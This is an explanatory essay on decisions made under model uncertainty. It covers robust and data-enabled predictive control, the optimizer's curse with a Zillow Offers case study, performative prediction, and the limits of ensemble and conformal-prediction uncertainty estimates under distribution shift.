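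The objective helps explain why the instability rate was still one in five after so many experiments. It penalized control effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviations, so the best controller does very little. In a one-variable version of the same problem, *a* is 1.01 and the optimal controller reduces the multiplier only to about 0.97. A controller designed for an estimate of 0.95 instead of 1.01 would be too weak to stop the growth. The earlier example could tolerate an error of up to 1 because its objective did not penalize control and the controller aimed to cancel the deviation completely.

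When certainty equivalence gave a stable loop, it often performed better than the robust method. Dean and colleagues also tried using the robust program only to ensure stability, without minimising its pessimistic bound on the control objective, and this performed nearly ten times better than the full robust method. Mania and colleagues explain that once the model is accurate enough, the stability requirement no longer restricts the choice of controller, and the program returns the certainty-equivalent one.

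The robust design is therefore safer when the dataset is small or the optimal controller would leave the loop barely stable. With plenty of data and a comfortable stability margin, treating the estimated model as exact usually performs better. The engineer can use the error estimate from the second step to judge which situation applies, provided that the machine still behaves as it did in the experiments. Dean and colleagues point out that strongly damped systems are easy to control but hard to learn about, because their response to a test signal soon fades into the noise, while the reverse is true of unstable systems.

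### Control without a fitted model

*Data-enabled predictive control* (DeePC) predicts what a machine will do by combining recordings of its past behavior, without first fitting a model.

Suppose an engineer has two hour-long recordings of a heated room, with temperatures in degrees above the outdoor temperature. In recording A, the room started at 10, the heater was off, and the room ended at 8. In recording B, it started at 10, the heater was at setting 1, and the room ended at 11. The room is now at 15, and the engineer wants it to be at 15 an hour from now.

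The program looks for a weight for each recording, *g*A and *g*B, that makes the blended start match the present and the blended end match the target:

10*g*A + 10*g*B = 15 and 8*g*A + 11*g*B = 15.

The solution is a weight of 0.5 for A and 1 for B. Applying the same weights to the heater settings gives 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the program sets the heater to 1. The room in this example follows the rule "next temperature = 0.8 × present temperature + 3 × heater setting", which gives 0.8 × 15 + 3 × 1 = 15. The program gets the right answer without working out the 0.8 or the 3. Blending works because, in a linear system, any weighted sum of possible histories is itself a possible history.

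Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2019), in *Regularized and Distributionally Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, describe the full procedure:

1. Record the machine's inputs and outputs while varying the inputs.
2. Cut the recording into overlapping stretches, each with a "past" part and a "future" part.
3. Find weights that make the blended past match the machine's latest measurements.
4. Among all such weights, choose those whose blended future has the lowest cost and respects the limits on the inputs.
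5. Apply the first one or more of the planned inputs, measure again and return to step 3.

The past part has to be long enough to determine the machine's internal state, such as a motor's speed when the sensor measures only its position. The inputs must also vary enough. If the heater had been off in both recordings, no blend of them could be used to predict the effect of heating. For a machine with one input and five internal variables, a program that uses 5 past steps and plans 20 steps ahead needs at least 59 measurements. When a linear system has no noise, DeePC performs exactly as well as *model predictive control*, the standard method that plans ahead in the same way using a model, if that model is correct.

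### How noise misleads the program, and how a penalty stops it

A third recording, C, repeats A with a slight measurement error. The room started at 10 with the heater off, but the thermometer read 8.1 at the end instead of 8. If heating costs money, the program can use C to find a plan that appears to keep the room at 15 with the heater off. It weights A by −28.5, B by 0 and C by 30, which gives a blended start of 15, a blended heater setting of 0 and a blended end of 15. In reality, the unheated room would cool to 12.

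The program has magnified an error of 0.1 thirtyfold because doing so lowered the predicted cost. More recordings would create more opportunities of this kind, since noise gives the program more ways to combine them. Coulson and colleagues report that an earlier version of DeePC needed extra penalty terms to work well on a simulated quadcopter with noise. One of them adds

*λ*(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + …)

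to the cost, which discourages large weights. Adding such a penalty is called *regularisation*. The researchers had introduced it as a practical fix, and the 2019 paper explains why it works.

If each recorded end temperature could be wrong by up to *ε*, the blended forecast could be wrong by up to *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1.5 for the honest plan and 58.5 for the plan without heating, so with *ε* at 0.1, their forecasts could be off by up to 0.15 and 5.85 degrees respectively. A program that minimises the *worst* possible distance from the target adds this maximum error to the cost, as a term with the same form as the penalty and *λ* equal to *ε*.

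The same argument works for probabilities. The engineer can consider every probability distribution under which the recordings differ from the measured ones by at most *ε* on average, instead of limiting each error to *ε*. If the cost is the distance from the target, the worst expected cost again equals the cost calculated from the recordings plus *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. Coulson and colleagues proved this equivalence for certain objective functions in linear systems with random disturbances. If the true distribution is among those considered, the worst expected cost is also an upper limit on the expected cost the controller will incur.

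Huang, Zhen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, plan for the worst case within a set of possible errors in the recordings. They show that two common penalties, one on the absolute values of the weights and one on their squares, are special cases of this approach. Their guarantee covers the machine's actual performance, even though noisy recordings prevent an accurate forecast. They tested the method in a detailed simulation of a converter that connects equipment to the power grid. *Quadratic Regularization of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2020) used the squared penalty in experiments on a power converter.

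*Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Data-enabled Predictive Control* (Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler, 2020) builds on the same researchers' 2019 work by adding limits on the machine's outputs that must hold with high probability, and illustrates the method with a flying robot. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) cites other applications, including motor drives, power plants and the damping of oscillations in power grids.

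### Which distributions should a design guard against?

DeePC with a penalty is one case of *distributionally robust optimisation*. The general method chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in a stated set:

minimise over decisions [ maximum over distributions *Q* in the set of (expected cost under *Q*) ].

If the set contains only the distribution in the records, the method is ordinary optimisation. If it contains every possible distribution, the method optimises for the single worst outcome. Sets in between guard against records that are somewhat misleading.

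Coulson and colleagues define their set by the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For example, shifting a shop's whole demand distribution up by five items gives a distance of 5. The set contains every distribution within a distance *ε* of the recorded one.

The choice of set matters as much as the method. Suppose the shop that orders 126 items considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance *ε* of the usual demand. The worst one moves some of the demand upwards, because a missed sale costs 9 and a leftover item only 1. This adds 9*ε* to the expected loss whatever the shop orders, so the best order is still 126. The order would stay the same even if the set were large enough to include the road closure, which is a distance of 50 from the usual demand.

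Suppose the owner instead uses a set with just two distributions, one for an open road and one for a closed road. The robust order is then about 107, with an expected loss of about 57 in either case. An order of 126 loses about 35 when the road is open and 76 when it is closed. The second set is far smaller than the first but gives more protection against the closure, though it leads to a higher loss on ordinary days. The owner had to think of the closure beforehand to include it in the set.

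The program that heats the room has a similar limitation. A small *ε* protects it against noisy thermometer readings, but not against someone leaving a window open. Suppose the room then keeps only 0.6 of its warmth each hour instead of 0.8. The program still blends recordings A and B, sets the heater to 1 and predicts 15 degrees, but the room cools to 12. At the next step the program measures 12, turns the heater up to 1.8 and again predicts 15. Feedback keeps the loop stable because the multiplier is off by only 0.2, but the room settles at 12.5 degrees while the program predicts 15 every hour.

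## What goes wrong when decisions are optimised on predictions?

The program that heated the room chose a bad plan because a small measurement error made it look good. Any search for the best option tends to pick options that such errors make look better than they are.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

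### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose two options are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is then right on average. But if we choose the option with the higher estimate, that estimate is +1 in three of the four possible cases and −1 only when both are too low, so it overstates the option's value by 0.5 on average.

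If all the options have equal value and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high on average by about 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. The forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

The curse weakens as the gap between the best option and the rest grows. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options differ by 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by 3, the average overestimate is only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse weakens more slowly than first reported.

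Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. If true values vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation *σ*, the corrected value is

*m* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (estimate − *m*).

Suppose *m* is 0 and both standard deviations are 1. The highest of ten estimates then averages 2.18, but the option with the highest estimate is worth only 1.09 on average. The formula removes this gap by halving every estimate. This keeps the options in the same order but can change the decision. If the best-looking option costs 1.5, it seems worth buying at an estimate of 2.18 but not at the corrected estimate of 1.09.

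Correction can also change the order of the options if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B.

The correction needs a good value for *τ*, the spread of the true values. An analyst who thinks *τ* is 2 when it is really 1 will correct 2.18 only to 1.74, which is still 0.65 too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, notes more generally that the method loses its guarantee if the prior assumptions are wrong. The analyst can estimate *τ*² by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates, but with only ten options, as in the example, the answer would typically be off by about 0.9 when the true value is 1.

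Companies that run many online experiments have more data to draw on, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a correction for them that depends less on the choice of prior, partly because it can adjust some experiments more than others. Another remedy, which the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions alongside the Bayesian one, is the parametric bootstrap. In its simplest form, the analyst treats the estimates as true, repeatedly adds new random errors and picks the winner, then measures the average overestimate. This tends to correct too little, because the estimates are more spread out than the true values.

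### What happened at Zillow Offers?

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. The company told shareholders in a letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because in the third quarter it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought, or 8% of Zillow's average sale price that year. The write-down also allows for selling costs, so not all of it is forecasting error.

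Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, lists write-downs of $407.9 million for the full year and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million for the segment that included home buying. The company described the overpayments as unintentional and blamed the closure on unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, which it said the pandemic and an unprecedented housing market had made worse.

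Selection by sellers could have caused overpayment even if the forecasts were unbiased. Suppose a company offers exactly what it thinks each home is worth, and sellers know the true value and accept only offers above it. The company then buys only the homes it has overvalued. Zillow reported that its public estimates had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. If the company's errors were that large and normally distributed, it would overpay by an average of 3.1% for listed homes and 8.6% for others. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. It arises in the same way as the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting.

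The second figure is close to the 8% write-down, but the match is weak evidence because real sellers don't know exactly what their homes are worth, and the public estimates were not the forecasts Zillow used to set its offers.

Selection also does not explain the timing. Sellers could reject low offers in every quarter, yet Zillow wrote that the business had shown promise in earlier ones. Rising prices might have hidden the overpayments, since an unexpected 5% gain before resale more than covers a 3% overpayment. But Zillow (2021) blamed volatility, telling investors on its earnings call that its forecasts had missed in both directions by more than it had modelled. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) fits this explanation, because the remaining homes sold faster and on better terms than the company had projected. An error that affects the whole market in one quarter can make a company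 overpay for thousands of homes without any selection.

People outside the company gave other explanations. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, the economist Ali Wolf said that "COVID broke our models". Investors who are suing Zillow allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to speed up buying, according to the court order *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). If they are right, part of the loss came from overriding the forecast. In *Zillow Group v. Jaeger* (2026), the company argues that it did not reveal its manual "overlays" until November 2021, so it does not seem to dispute that they existed. The two sides do dispute the overlays' effect, and the claim has not yet gone to trial. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

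The documents show that Zillow overpaid for homes and that its forecasts were too inaccurate for its business, but they don't show that the optimizer's curse was the cause. A direct test would compare Zillow's forecast errors on homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offer and sold to someone else.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Selection can mislead a buyer even if the purchase doesn't affect the home's value. Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call these forecasts *performative* in *Performative Prediction*, and give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

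The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. If *θ* stands for a model's settings, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using it, then each round of retraining chooses

next *θ* = the settings with the lowest average error on *D*(current *θ*).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Such a model makes the best possible predictions for the conditions its own use creates.

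Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the settings change by one unit, the data distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most *ε*. *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the error measure curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, much as each correction by the ship's autopilot multiplied its error by 0.9 or 1.1.

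For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so *ε* must be below 1, which means the outcome must change by less than the forecast does.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a main road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. If the average delay in minutes is 30 − 0.5 × forecast, the stable forecast is 20, because a forecast of 20 produces an average delay of 20. If drivers respond more strongly and the average delay is 44 − 1.2 × forecast, the stable forecast is also 20. In the table, both cases start with a forecast of 21, and each new forecast is the average delay that the last one produced. In the final column, each new forecast is instead the average delay under the last two forecasts, once two are available.

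| Times retrained | Weak response (*ε* = 0.5) | Strong response (*ε* = 1.2) | Strong response, last two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |

Each retraining halves the error with the weak response but increases it by 20% with the strong one. Since a delay cannot be negative, the forecast under the strong response ends up alternating between 0 and 44 minutes. More traffic data would not help, because the app already measures every average delay exactly, but using older data does help in this case. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves more generally that training on data from up to five past deployments can match or widen the range of cases with guaranteed convergence.

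The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can converge without it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the condition does not require the model to be able to represent the true relationship. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records but simulated how applicants responded, so their experiment does not show how large *ε* is for real borrowers.

A stable forecast can still be harmful. Suppose a bank sets interest rates based on its predicted default rate, and those interest rates make the actual default rate 5% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank starts by predicting 5%, it will see 7.5% of borrowers default, then 8.75% after retraining, and further retraining will settle at 10%. The prediction is then perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal that half of the defaults happen only because the bank predicted them.

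The model with the lowest error may influence the outcome even more than the stable model does. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias moves towards the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model gives heads a probability of 72%. The most accurate model gives it 75%, because a forecast further from 50% makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The two forecasts are close when the coin's bias responds only weakly to the forecast.

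Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose a school tutors all pupils whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 30%. One group has a 40% risk without tutoring and a 20% risk with it. The model first predicts 40%, so the school tutors the group, and only 20% drop out. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the school stops the tutoring, and the dropout rate returns to 40%. The predictions will keep alternating between 40% and 20% each time the model is retrained.

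The school needs to predict what would happen without tutoring. But if it tutors every pupil in the group, its latest records will include no untutored pupils from that group.

### Why good control produces uninformative records

The same difficulty affects machines. Take the earlier one-variable system, but suppose the engineer also doesn't know how strongly the action *u* affects it:

next *x* = *ax* + *bu* + noise.

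With the same control rule as before, *u* = −*kx*, this becomes

next *x* = (*a* − *bk*)*x* + noise.

The records determine *a* − *bk* but not *a* or *b* separately. If *k* is 1.2 and *x* shows no tendency to persist, then *a* − 1.2*b* is 0. This fits *a* = 1.2 with *b* = 1 and *a* = 3.6 with *b* = 3 equally well, and more measurements under the same controller would not distinguish them. If an engineer then lowers *k* to 0.8 to save energy, the multiplier will be 0.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, which makes the system unstable.

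A good controller also keeps the machine close to its target, so the records contain few examples of other conditions. A greenhouse that stays between 19 and 21 degrees for ten years produces a lot of data, but none of it shows how the heating system performs at 5 degrees. The owner would need that information if the boiler failed in winter.

One remedy is to vary the actions on purpose. Around 1960, Alexander Feldbaum, working in the Soviet Union, introduced the term *dual control* for choosing actions both to steer a system and to learn about it. In the example, the engineer could add a random test signal with standard deviation *s* to each action. If the true *b* is 1, the variance of *x* rises from 1 to 1 + *s*², and after *N* steps the engineer knows *b* to within about 1/(*s*√*N*).

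Suppose the engineer wants an error of 0.1. A test signal with *s* = 0.5 takes 400 steps and adds 0.25 to the variance at each step, for a total of 100. A signal with *s* = 1 takes only 100 steps but adds 1 at each, which also totals 100. In this example, the engineer can learn faster by using a stronger signal, but the total added variance stays the same. Halving the error would quadruple that total.

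Whether it is worth disturbing a system to learn more about it depends on how long the engineer will use the controller and whether its settings need to change. In principle, a computer can find the best balance between learning and control by considering every possible future measurement and how it would affect later decisions. But the number of possibilities grows so quickly that engineers can do this exactly only for small problems, so they usually add a modest test signal or use another approximation.

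A lender faces the same choice about applicants it refuses. Suppose it earns 10 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 100 on each default. It refuses a group of applicants because its model predicts that 15% of them would default. Lending to 320 of them, chosen at random, would measure the default rate to within about two percentage points. If the model is right, the trial would lose about 2,080. If the true rate is only 5%, the lender is forgoing a profit of 4.5 on each loan it refuses, or 22,500 a year if 5,000 such people apply. Counting only the next year's profits, the trial is worth running if the lender thinks there is at least an 8% chance that the true rate is 5%.

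That calculation leaves out the borrowers who default because of the trial. In child protection, choosing at random which families not to visit could lead to a death. A less harmful option is to experiment only on borderline cases. For example, a school with 50 tutoring places and 80 pupils of similar risk could hold a lottery. This would help as many pupils as choosing by score and would provide a comparison group, but the results would apply only to pupils near the borderline.

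### Do risk scores help the people they rank?

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) uses almost ten years of data to study an early-warning system that predicts which pupils in the state are likely to drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no benefit.

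They also argue that schools may not need individual scores. Dropping out is so closely tied to a pupil's school and district that a rule based only on those could direct help about as efficiently as individual scores. For example, if pupils have a 30% risk at one school and a 3% risk at another, knowing which school they attend gives most of the useful ranking. This objection applies even if the individual scores are accurate, so more data about each pupil would not answer it.

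In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make a broader critique of systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them. They identify recurring flaws, including distribution shift, limits to prediction and the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing what would change it. They argue that these flaws undermine the usual reason for adopting such systems, which is the claim that they are accurate, fair and efficient.

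Defenders reply that people also make poor predictions, so predictive systems should be compared with existing practice. The best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied New York judges' decisions about whom to release before trial. They estimated that ranking defendants by a learned risk score could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

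Their data had the same problem as the lender's, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed. The gains are still simulated, on the assumption that judges would follow the score.

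A field experiment can avoid that assumption. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether American child-protection workers could see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. They found that children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers could see the score. Workers could still ignore it, so the experiment measured the effect of giving them a forecast rather than replacing their judgement with one.

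## Can a system tell when its own prediction is unreliable?

A caseworker who can overrule a risk score needs to know when to distrust it, and a driver who can take over from a car's software needs to know when to distrust the software. If the software is supposed to hand over control, it must also detect when its own predictions are unreliable. One sign of an unreliable prediction is that several models fit the same records equally well but give different forecasts. They cannot all be right, and the records don't show which one is.

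Engineers can produce such models by training one design several times with different random starting values or different random samples of the data. The result is an *ensemble* of models, whereas a weather service's ensemble often consists of simulated futures from a single model. Bayesian methods extend the idea to every possible setting of a model's parameters. They give each setting a probability, based on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data, and average the settings' forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so many engineers use a small ensemble as a rough substitute.

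### What disagreement measures

Suppose ten models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. For Anna, all ten give 50%. For Ben, five give 10% and five give 90%. The average is 50% for both patients, but it is less certain for Ben because the models' estimates differ. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure about an estimate of 20%.

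The usual way to separate the two uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the separate forecasts + disagreement.

For Anna, this gives 1 = 1 + 0, and for Ben, 1 = 0.47 + 0.53. Researchers usually call the average entropy "aleatoric uncertainty" and the disagreement "epistemic uncertainty".

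Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that calling these terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" overstates what they measure. Both terms are computed from the models, so they only estimate how much uncertainty more data would remove, and the estimates can be poor.

Suppose a Bayesian model starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then observes ten heads in ten tosses. It gives heads a probability of 11/12 on the next toss, which has an entropy of 0.41 bits. By the formula, 0.36 bits of this are noise and only 0.05 are missing knowledge. But if the coin has two heads, more tosses would eventually remove all 0.41 bits. The model's assumptions allow for such a coin and its calculation is correct, but ten tosses are too few to determine how much of the uncertainty is noise.

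How much uncertainty data can remove also depends on which data someone collects, as with the greenhouse whose records covered only 19 to 21 degrees. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore define reducible uncertainty only for a stated way of collecting data. They measure uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best. This is the variance of the forecast for squared error and its entropy for log loss, so two people with the same forecast may need different measures of uncertainty if their losses differ.

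The standard measures still have a use. In experiments reported by Bickford Smith and colleagues, disagreement was better than total entropy for choosing which cases to label next, although it was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They caution, however, that a model's own uncertainty does not show whether to trust it, which requires checking against real outcomes. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds with a different breakdown that includes a separate term for the model's bias relative to an external standard.

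### Why models trained alike can agree and be wrong

Suppose the shop fits 20 models, each to a random resample of its last 400 days of sales. Each model forecasts the average of its own sample, so nearly all the forecasts fall between 98 and 102. Then the council closes the road and demand drops to 50, but the models' forecasts still differ by only a few items.

For any ensemble that forecasts a number,

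average squared error of the models = squared error of their average forecast + spread of the models around that average.

On the first day of the closure, the two terms on the right are about 2,500 and 1, and the ensemble can measure only the second. All 20 models learned from days when the road was open, so they share the same error, as would a thousand more models trained on those days.

The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones also largely agreed with each other while being badly wrong, as did the 50 copies of ResNet-50 tested on pixelated photographs. Agreement among networks is therefore only weak evidence that their training data is complete, although disagreement is good evidence that something is missing from it.

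### An interval with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* measures how wrong a model has been on cases outside its training data, instead of relying on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, called *split* conformal prediction:

1. Divide the records in two and fit a model to one half.
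2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each case in the other half, the calibration set.
3. Sort these *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For a new case, give an interval that extends by this amount on either side of the model's forecast.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the half-width of the interval is the 90th smallest error. For the shop on ordinary days, this would be about 33, which gives an interval from 67 to 133.

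To see why this works, imagine adding tomorrow's error to the 99 and sorting all 100. If tomorrow is like the calibration days, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is 90%, and in that case the interval contains tomorrow's demand. In general,

probability that the interval contains the outcome ≥ 1 − *α*.

The argument doesn't use the model, so the guarantee holds however bad the model is. A worse model only makes the interval wider. If the shop's model always forecast 90 instead of 100, the half-width would rise to about 37. With fewer than nine calibration errors, the required position is beyond the end of the list and the interval has to be infinite.

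The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. The true coverage of an interval built from a particular set of 99 errors depends on which errors the set contains, and would typically be between 87% and 93%.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a sequence of open-road days followed by a closed-road day is not, because the closed-road day was not equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. On the first day of the closure, the interval from 67 to 133 has only about a 4% chance of containing the shop's demand.

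### What an average can hide

Even with exchangeable data, 90% coverage is an average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the total, the range could be wrong for all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by being right for 94.7% of the others.

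Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people of exactly their own age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues describe earlier work proving that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. The proof applies to measurements on a continuous scale, where no two patients are exactly alike. The guarantee is impossible because outcomes might be completely different for the one kind of patient missing from the records.

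Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups chosen afterwards. One crude way to meet it is to use 99% intervals for everybody. At most 1% of all cases are then misses, so even if they all fell within one group that made up a tenth of the population, they would be at most a tenth of that group. For the shop, this would increase the intervals' half-width from 33 to about 52. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions, no method can do much better than this.

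A system can give more reliable intervals for particular groups if someone names those groups in advance. For example, a clinic with 99 calibration errors from patients under 25 can calculate a separate interval for them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a related problem, in which the mix of groups changes after calibration. Standard conformal prediction missed its target in some of the test environments, which mixed 26 groups in different proportions. Designing for the worst group met the target in every environment but made the prediction sets far too cautious. Methods that adapted to the mix met it with less cautious sets.

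### Correcting the interval after each error

If conditions change, an obvious response is to widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turn this into a rule. At step *t*, the interval uses a miss rate *α*ₜ, which may differ from the target *α*. Once the outcome is known, the rule sets

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

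where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size *γ* controls how strongly each result counts. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.02, a miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.018 and a success raises it by 0.002.

Suppose the road closes and demand is exactly 50 every day. To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose also that the shop still forecasts 100 and keeps its old calibration errors, which follow a normal curve.

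| Day of closure | *α*ₜ | Interval | Does it contain 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 67 to 133 | No |
| 2 | 0.082 | 65 to 135 | No |
| 3 | 0.064 | 63 to 137 | No |
| 4 | 0.046 | 60 to 140 | No |
| 5 | 0.028 | 56 to 144 | No |
| 6 | 0.010 | 48 to 152 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.012 | 49.8 to 150.2 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.014 | 51 to 149 | No |
| 9 | −0.004 | Unlimited | Yes |

After day 8 the interval misses one day in ten, as intended. But the shop had to be wrong for five days first, and recovery sometimes makes the interval too wide to be useful. With a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the first 20 days would all be misses. A larger step reacts faster but makes the interval fluctuate more in ordinary times. Under their theory, larger steps are better where conditions change more, but users seldom know in advance how much conditions will change. *Conformal Inference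 for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up on this problem, also points out that much of the original theory relies on assumptions that do not suit changing data.

Gibbs and Candès proved that after *T* steps the share of misses differs from *α* by at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*Tγ*).

This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, without assuming exchangeability. For the shop, the bound is 46/*T*, so the guarantee takes 4,600 days, or more than 12 years, to come within one percentage point. It also covers only the long-run average, so a rule that gave an unlimited interval nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would satisfy it too.

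In practice the method can do better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and published detailed results for four where the fixed method had clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For all four, the adaptive method's coverage over any two-year period stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

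New stock prices arrive every day, so errors in predicting them can be measured quickly. A child-protection office that waits a year for an outcome would take at least that long to discover that its prediction intervals are too narrow. A lender never observes the error in its prediction about an applicant it refuses.

### Prediction sets in the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested these methods on supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of the eight tasks was to predict one detail of an order, such as its payment terms or the office that would handle it. When the answer is a category, conformal prediction gives a set of categories instead of an interval. It starts with the most probable category and adds more until it reaches a calibrated threshold.

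Lee trained decision-tree models on records from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on records from the next few months, and tested them on later ones. The target was 90%. Each figure below is an average over 50 training runs.

| Predicted detail | Possible categories | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
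| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the tasks with the worst failures, the prediction sets became smaller as coverage collapsed, so a user would have seen growing confidence instead of a warning. Disagreement between the 50 runs before deployment did not reliably predict which tasks would fail. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with only eight tasks. Three standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the sales-office task, where nothing went wrong.

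Lee found that a model's reliance on its most important input was a better predictor of its loss of coverage. Two of the badly affected models relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and the test records. Across 16 tasks from various fields, the rank correlation between this reliance and the loss of coverage was 0.85. This check is promising, but it worked much less well for random forests and neural networks, and Lee chose it after comparing several alternatives on the same eight tasks.

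The adaptive rule restored much of the lost coverage but, as in the shop, it did so by making the prediction sets larger. For one task with 459 possible categories, the sets grew to contain between 74% and 89% of them, or roughly 340 to 410. A planner can learn from a set that large that the model has become useless, but can't use it to make a choice.

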